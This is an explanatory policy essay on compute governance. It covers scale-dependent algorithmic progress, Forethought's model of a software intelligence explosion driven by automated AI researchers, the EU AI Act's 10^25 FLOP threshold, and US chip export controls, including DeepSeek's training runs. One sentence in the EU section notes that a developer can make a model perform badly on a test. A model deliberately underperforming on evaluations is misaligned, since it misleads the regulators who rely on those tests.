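Scale dependence also complicates estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. If a series of Transformers is trained with ever more compute using the same methods, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress that researchers credit to new algorithms may therefore come from larger training runs. A law that stopped the largest runs from growing would stop that part of the progress, even if it did not restrict research.

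On the same evidence, small models have gained little. Leaving aside gains that depend on scale, the methods in the experiments and in the wider literature together improve efficiency by less than a factor of 100 over more than a decade. The compute that small models need to match GPT-4 has nevertheless fallen steeply since 2023, and much of that fall is probably due to better data, post-training and distillation, which the experiments did not test. Epoch AI observes that models kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, and finds better data the more likely explanation. Small developers can benefit from all three of these improvements, so slow progress in network design gives regulators little reassurance.

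### Experiments with nanoGPT

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* directly tests which improvements work on small models. The researchers call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with a lot of compute. They trained nanoGPT, a simple language model for experiments, at two sizes, adding or removing individual methods. They estimated how much more compute the plain version would need to reach the same accuracy. One of the researchers, Josephson (2025), describes the model in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* as a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a ninth of the original's 1.5 billion.

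Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times: layer normalisation (an older relative of RMSNorm), a way of encoding word order, and FlashAttention. The methods the researchers had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse, but as the model grew, it performed about as well with them as without them. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It offered little when its inventors tried it on small models in 2019, but became important once models were large enough for memory to be scarce.

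The gain of 3.5 is easier to interpret for some rules than for others, because FlashAttention makes chips finish sooner without reducing the number of operations. Any part of the gain that comes from FlashAttention helps a developer who is allowed only a few chips, but not one who must stay below a FLOP cap.

The evidence for compute-dependent methods is thinner, because matching an older method does not prove that a new one will overtake it in larger models. The researchers relied on published results for that, often from the inventors themselves. They credit the mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of a model for each piece of text, with about a sevenfold gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain at twofold or less, and warns that inventors' estimates tend to be much higher than those in later comparisons. Josephson's guess that compute-dependent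 methods account for around 99 per cent of all past gains may be too high for the same reason.

### Inventing, testing and using a method

The Transformer's inventors needed less computing power than one H100 provides, but the Transformer's advantage grew more with scale than that of any other algorithm in the studies. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed its invention but stopped anyone from using it to build GPT-4.

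Before using a new method at full scale, developers have to find out whether it keeps working in larger models. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, made the same observation, according to Epoch AI. Researchers without large clusters may therefore have many promising ideas but no way to tell which ones are worth using in a large model.

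Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about automated AI research, doubts that this matters so much. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though very few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading companies now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Independent researchers rarely have that many, so the companies can still spot compute-dependent methods that others would miss.

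If Josephson is right, a rule that limits only the largest training runs will do little to slow the discovery of new methods, because it leaves companies enough chips for medium-sized experiments. A rule that also limited those experiments would slow discovery more, but it would cover many more clusters. Barnett expects that scarcity could also push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small models. Those methods most help a developer to build a dangerous model within the limit, so a strict limit could slow research overall and still become ineffective sooner than that slowdown would suggest.

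Scale dependence also weakens the case for the opposite policy, restricting algorithms but not chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will be ineffective without limits on compute. Developers without new algorithms could still gain more from the Transformer by training larger models.

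### AI systems as researchers

People have made most of these discoveries so far. If AI systems took over the work, the number of researchers would depend on how many copies of them the available chips could run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

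Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a cluster that has trained one can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But better algorithms would reduce that time, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time of software efficiency could fall from about six months to one or two.

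After that, each improvement lets the same chips run more researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Forethought gives the example of an automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

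Let $\rho$ be the number of times that software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes $2^{1/\rho}$ times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling changes by the factor

$$2^{1/\rho - 1}$$

which is below one, so that progress accelerates, whenever $\rho$ is greater than one.

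Forethought estimates $\rho$ from past human research. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and its estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raises the range to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and post-training, which the efficiency data mostly don't capture. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and automated researchers would not. An explosion may or may not occur within this final range, and Forethought considers one reasonably likely but is not confident either way.

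### Whether fixed hardware would stop the acceleration

Critics think the lack of new chips would matter more than this. AI researchers have to run experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. A new frontier model can also take months to train, which would delay each round of improvement.

Forethought offers several ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Automated researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Other improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for a finished model, need few large experiments. Developers could also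 use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. A thirtyfold gain could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model.

Scale dependence is a problem for this reply. If a method's benefit appears only in large models, a small experiment can miss it however well the researcher plans it. Researchers with growing budgets could also look for methods at scales nobody had tried, but on fixed hardware they would run out of new scales. Forethought acknowledges that this could make improvements much harder to find than the historical data suggest.

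Epoch AI adds that the usual estimates of $\rho$ are too high because they credit researchers with progress that actually came from larger training runs. Many of the estimates also err in the other direction by assuming that efficiency improves only threefold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the rate at about tenfold, which would raise $\rho$ several times over. Its author thinks that the first correction matters more and that an explosion is less likely than he used to believe, though still possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a single year at about 15 per cent. He is less sure that a shortage of compute would hold back progress from better data, such as better practice environments for training AI agents.

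Measurements have not settled the dispute. In 2025 Forethought cited AI researchers who said a coding assistant had about doubled their programming productivity, and METR's finding that OpenAI's o1-preview made headway on two of seven research tasks. Later models have long since surpassed both systems, and programming speed does not measure how quickly a company finds better algorithms. In 2026 Scher wrote that frontier companies were working to automate their researchers' labour, that people were still important in the process, and that the public evidence does not establish how far compute holds back frontier research.

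Epoch AI suggests testing this by repeating the scaling experiments with much more compute and observing how progress changes when researchers run short of chips. Forethought wants AI companies to measure their own software progress, test new models on research tasks, and disclose the rate of progress to trusted outsiders. A company could then promise not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent one, unless it adds extra safeguards.

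### When a chip limit would fail quickly

The value of $\rho$ makes a large difference to how long a chip limit lasts. Take a limit set a hundred times below the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. Suppose that the first doubling of software takes a month, that $\rho$ stays constant, and that each doubling halves the training compute for that capability:

| $\rho$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to use up the hundredfold margin | Time to use up another |
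|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 months | over 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.6 months | about 4 days |

Even if progress slows, the first margin disappears about as fast as it would at a steady twentyfold a year. A regulator who then lowered the limit by another factor of a hundred would have more than ten years before the new limit failed. If progress accelerates, no amended limit would last long enough to be useful. Forethought expects $\rho$ to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits, so the four-day figure illustrates the formula and is not a forecast.

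The times in the table assume that the new methods work on small clusters and that other developers can obtain them. Chip limits would fail fastest if $\rho$ stayed above one on fixed hardware and the resulting methods also worked in small models. A single leak could then let an unmonitored group train a dangerous model. If the methods worked only at scale, a small group that stole them would gain much less, and limits on large clusters would still hold it back. But the owners of existing large data centres could still improve their models very quickly without buying a chip or starting a larger training run. Inspectors would know where those data centres were, but they could infer little about what the models could do from the number of chips inside.

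## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Article 51 classifies some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP belongs in this class. Developers of models above the threshold take on extra duties, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. Unlike some proposed treaties, the Act does not cap training compute.

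### Duties above the threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). These systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

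Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold, or after they learn that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, in its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to know beforehand that a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate compute for large runs in advance. The AI Office can therefore learn of a large model while its developer is still training it.

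A provider can contest the classification by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands. Heim and Koessler welcome this option because training compute is a crude measure and some large models may turn out to be harmless. But a provider that notifies early has no finished model to test, so it would have to argue from the model's design or from experience with similar models.

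The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security and external evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

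The threshold still relies on what providers say about their own training runs. Ansari points out that the EU has no independent technical way to verify the compute figures or find undisclosed runs.

### Designation below the threshold

A model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP can also belong to the class. Article 51 covers any model with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the threshold is only presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

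Annex XIII's criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the model's types of input and output, and its capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces a paragraph from the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions autonomy and access to tools. Reach is another criterion, and the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, examines this criterion. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

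A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and, if it disagrees with the classification, prove its case. For models below the threshold, the Commission usually has to notice the model, assess it and justify a decision. In principle, a provider must also notify the Commission of a smaller model that matches the best ones, but it would have to make that judgement itself. Heim and Koessler call the compute threshold the most concrete route into the class. As better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer FLOP, more of the work of classifying models therefore moves from companies to the AI Office.

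### The power to change the number

The Act's drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a supplementary rule it adopts under powers the Act gives it, without reopening the whole Act. Recital 111 describes the $10^{25}$ figure as an initial threshold and calls for benchmarks to supplement it.

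The threshold had not changed by the summer of 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The consolidated text of that date, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ and marks no amendment to the article.

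In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to an update, although *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically.

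### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

The threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, it has to rise as developers train larger ones.

By a rough calculation, these aims diverge quickly. Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. Over that time, a threshold tied to a fixed capability would have to fall each year by the factor of catch-up progress, for which 3 and 10 are plausible values. A threshold tied to the frontier would have to rise about fourfold a year, the rate at which Heim and Koessler report that the compute of large training runs grew. They also put the hardware cost of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run at about 7 million dollars, assuming cheap chip rental at 2024 prices.

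| Aim | Threshold after 2.5 years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability, threefold progress a year | $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 450,000 dollars |
| Fixed capability, tenfold progress a year | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 22,000 dollars |
| No change | $10^{25}$ | 7 million dollars |
| Frontier, fourfold growth a year | $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 220 million dollars |

The threshold for the frontier is 500 to 10,000 times as high as the threshold for a fixed capability. A regulator who chose the lower threshold would have to supervise training runs that a university department could pay for. Heim and Koessler see a dilemma, because a lower threshold also covers start-ups and academics, who can least afford the compliance work, and gives the regulator many more models to oversee.

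The Act seems meant to cover whichever models are at the frontier at the time. Its definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, and Heim and Koessler argue that the drafters would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models of 2023. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission similarly describes the class as the most advanced models at a given time, plus any with an equivalent impact, and expects its membership to change as the technology advances and society adapts.

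On this reading the threshold should rise, and the algorithmic improvements mentioned in Article 51(3) can affect how fast. Such improvements are usually a reason to lower the threshold, but they also help the leading developers. If a leading developer can build the best model of the year without the year's largest training run, a threshold that follows the frontier should rise more slowly than the largest runs do. The article's mention of hardware efficiency is harder to explain. Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips do not change what a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP can do.

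A threshold that follows the frontier also stops covering models whose abilities have not changed. This makes sense if society has adapted to them, for example by repairing the software flaws they could find. Because of this possibility, Heim and Koessler say that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. This reasoning is less convincing for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

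Legislators could also make the threshold adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it an order of magnitude below the compute of the largest training run at any time. The Commission would not have to keep amending the threshold, but one company's spending would determine every other developer's duties. This approach would also assume that the largest run produces the most capable model, and OpenAI's releases in 2025 showed that this can be wrong.

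### Gaining ability without the FLOP

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp shows how much efficient training can reduce the compute a capable model needs. In Scher's data, it took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and scored about three times as high as GPT-4 on the Intelligence Index. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that probably exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP. If both estimates are right, the Act presumes systemic risk in GPT-4 but not in the newer, much more capable DeepSeek model.

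Part of the gap could exist because outside estimates can miss compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which Recital 111 includes. However, the true figure would have to be 2.6 times the estimate to reach the threshold. The Commission could also designate the model, but only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models of the time, which would require more than outperforming GPT-4.

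Distillation opens a different gap, because the smaller model benefits from training compute that went into another model. Suppose that a developer has a large teacher model with $N_t$ active parameters write $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and trains a student with $N_s$ parameters on them. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six, so the compute that Recital 111 clearly covers is

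$$C \approx 6N_sD + 2N_tD$$

If a teacher of 200 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student of 10 billion parameters, training the student takes $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and generating the text takes $4 \times 10^{24}$. Counting the synthetic data makes the total almost eight times as large, but still less than half the threshold. The formula leaves out the teacher's own training, which may have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP or more and which Recital 111 does not mention. A developer who distils a rival's model through a paid service may not know how large the teacher is.

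Reasoning models gain ability from compute both during training and when they answer questions, but the Act counts only the training compute. This includes the compute developers use to train a model to work through problems at length, which Recital 111 covers as an activity that enhances the model before deployment. The finished model performs better when it uses more compute on each answer, but that compute is excluded.

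Counting inference compute as well would not solve the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so a long answer of 10,000 tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. That is less than a ten-billionth of its training compute, although such long answers are a large part of why the model performs so well. Total inference compute across all users would be large, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity.

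The biggest developers also moved effort away from pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got more for its money by expanding post-training on a smaller model than it would have by repeating GPT-4.5's huge pre-training run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again.

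A threshold set at GPT-4.5's training compute to catch only frontier models would have missed GPT-5, the stronger model, while catching GPT-4.5. The current threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP probably catches both, since nothing in Epoch AI's comparison suggests that GPT-5 used less compute than that. The risk of missing the best model therefore grows as the Commission raises the threshold towards the compute of the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues' threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would leave a much smaller margin for such a reversal than the current one does.

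### Fixed thresholds as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in 2024, before reasoning models were common. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Training compute correlates with a model's error in predicting text, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with risk. Because all three correlations are loose, Heim and Koessler concede much of her criticism and call compute a very crude proxy.

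Defenders of the threshold argue that it only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests should then determine which safeguards each model needs, and a harmless model can leave the class. European law already sorts online platforms in a similar way. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their systemic risks, whether or not they have done harm.

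Heim and Koessler also argue that the alternatives to training compute are worse at this early stage. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, and a developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable. Effective compute would account for better algorithms, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. The number of users is unknown before release. These measures are more useful when combined with training compute, and American legislators have added a company's revenue as another criterion.

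Hooker was right that a fixed number would age quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing $10^{25}$ FLOP, and they thought that, beyond the models already estimated to have passed it, there were at most a few more. Less than two years later, Bertuzzi wrote of tens of models above the threshold. By then, some models below it had overtaken GPT-4. The threshold now covers many models that are no longer at the frontier and misses some that are better than those it was written for.

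Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update their thresholds. They recommended checking at least every couple of months whether the similar threshold in an American executive order, revoked in January 2025, needed changing. Their defence depends on such updates, but the Commission has made none, and the EU's threshold has stayed the same since 2023.

Some of their technical expectations have also held up poorly. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the general-purpose models they knew of. Now that developers spend heavily on training models to reason, the Act's broader count looks like the better choice. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a model that had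 used eleven times as much compute, although better data and a more efficient design probably account for part of that. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but only about a year after they wrote, GPT-5 reversed the order of OpenAI's two largest releases of 2025.

The evidence supports them on the broader relationship between compute and capability. In Mertens and colleagues' data, training compute was the largest factor in progress at the frontier, whether or not reasoning models were included. A model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP is still very unlikely to be among the best in the world. Regulators can learn more from training compute than from any other measure available before training begins, so $10^{25}$ FLOP remains a reasonable threshold for questioning a developer, though falling below it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

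Using the threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models above it, because the provider knows that its model is in the class and can argue that it does not belong there. The filter does little about dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody has to examine them further unless the provider comes forward or the Commission acts. Better algorithms enlarge that group, and raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would enlarge it further. The AI Office would then handle fewer notifications but depend more on designation. Yet the February note that prioritised reviewing the threshold listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to de-prioritise, and LexisNexis could not say whether the Commission would still adopt them in 2026. If the Commission raises the threshold before settling those criteria, some capable models will leave the class before the AI Office has a clear basis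 for bringing them back.

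## American chip export controls and Chinese AI developers

The EU's threshold is based on the number of operations in a training run, regardless of where the chips came from. American export controls instead limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, how many they can rent abroad. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says the goal was to slow China's development of AI. Better algorithms do not automatically defeat that goal, because American developers use them too, but they do affect how much a given loss of chips delays Chinese developers.

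### From buying chips to renting them

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, defined the restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has slower links between chips, and sold it legally in China until BIS tightened the definition in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023.

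In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. AI chips need this memory to supply data quickly enough, so the controls also limit how many good chips China can make. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times.

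American policy then loosened. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Late in 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed such sales to be approved case by case.

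Approvals were a poor measure of deliveries. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved shipments of 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had requested. Reuters reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* that it could not establish how many arrived. Nvidia earned 2.4 billion dollars from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, and then stopped shipping them, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Chinese government had in effect blocked H200 imports to help domestic chipmakers.

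Chinese companies could still rent access to restricted chips abroad. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they did not expressly cover data centres that were owned by non-Chinese companies and sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The research institute Carnegie Endowment (2026), which called these rentals perfectly legal, reported in May 2026 that cloud companies were investing more than 21 billion dollars in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years.

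By November 2026, rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, according to a model by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share was about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the rented share of all Chinese compute at nearly a quarter and adds another fifth for smuggled chips. If the institute's estimates are right, more than two fifths of China's supply came through channels the controls had missed or failed to close.

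### The remote-access rule

BIS released a rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. Covered companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

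The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

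The threshold is based on processing power, so a data centre operator cannot avoid it by installing fewer, faster chips. Splitting the chips among several sites does not help either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the processing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked into a single pool.

Chip sellers must obtain the results of a data centre's checks on the customers who rent from it, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt. The duty to check also covers non-Chinese customers who train models for Chinese companies.

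The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre. If an operator starts using them for covered customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing providers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

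The US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use, because it sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips designed in China.

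### Doubts about enforcement

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether existing law gives BIS the authority for every part of the rule. The doubt arises because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, since the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it the authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS nevertheless claims that the 2023 rules already covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the compute, which would make some earlier rentals violations too.

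Even if the rule is legally sound, much of its effect would depend on decisions that BIS has yet to make. BIS will review licence applications case by case and has published no criteria. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, operator of the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that appears to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exemption does not cover systems that generate content, but BIS would have to verify what ByteDance runs on the chips, and if it interpreted the exemption generously, a large share of the rented compute could be exempt.

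The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. Chinese companies are looking for capacity there and in Europe through local entities without obvious Chinese ties, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The rule does cover European data centres, so that route depends on concealment. People in the industry told the newspaper that it would be risky and that clusters big enough for training would be hard to find.

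Smuggling through intermediaries is another problem, which location checks on chips are meant to reduce. The American government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the BIS rule is a major step but that its effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain because, a week after the rule's release, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into bringing back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage.

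### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

People who argue that better algorithms have overcome the export controls usually cite DeepSeek's models. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Both performed close to the leading American models of the time and reportedly cost a few million dollars to train.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls. V3 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with good chips that the rules had failed to cover, not what it could do without such chips.

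DeepSeek reduced the work in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. A compressed form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, saves memory. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while they exchanged data, which reduced the delays caused by the H800's slow links. The controls probably did encourage this last efficiency gain.

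The well-known cost of 5.6 million dollars is an estimate of chip rental for one training run:

$$2.788 \text{ million chip-hours} \times 2 \text{ dollars} \approx 5.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

About 2.66 million of those hours went to pre-training, and the rest to handling longer texts and to post-training. DeepSeek stated that the figure omits earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, data and the price of the chips. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a further 294,000 dollars for R1, which likewise excludes the cost of V3. A competitor who knew exactly what to do might repeat the final runs for about 6 million dollars, but discovering the methods cost more.

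V3's efficiency was also close to the trend. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, the usual formula gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months before DeepSeek-V3, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. The compute requirement had therefore fallen by a factor of about 6.4, or a little under threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates of catch-up progress. The true rate was higher because V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, but these numbers can be explained without a sudden break in the trend.

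A cluster of 757 H100s, just below the new rule's threshold, could supply V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months. If the compute needed for V3's abilities falls tenfold a year, the same cluster could train an equally able model in about two weeks a year later. The threshold adjusts for faster chips but not for better algorithms, so BIS would have to lower it to keep a fixed capability out of reach. For now, it is low enough to keep Chinese developers behind the frontier, because the leading models of 2026 need far larger clusters.

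### Leading Chinese models in 2026

Chinese developers kept using advanced Nvidia chips after V3. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers carry signs of training on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Chinese companies could get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds*. Nvidia denied any knowledge of this.

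The most prominent case is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training it on Nvidia servers in Thailand and of distilling an American model. No court or agency has tested the accusation, according to Gear Live. Moonshot attributes the model's performance to changes in its architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model with a new architecture still has to be trained on chips.

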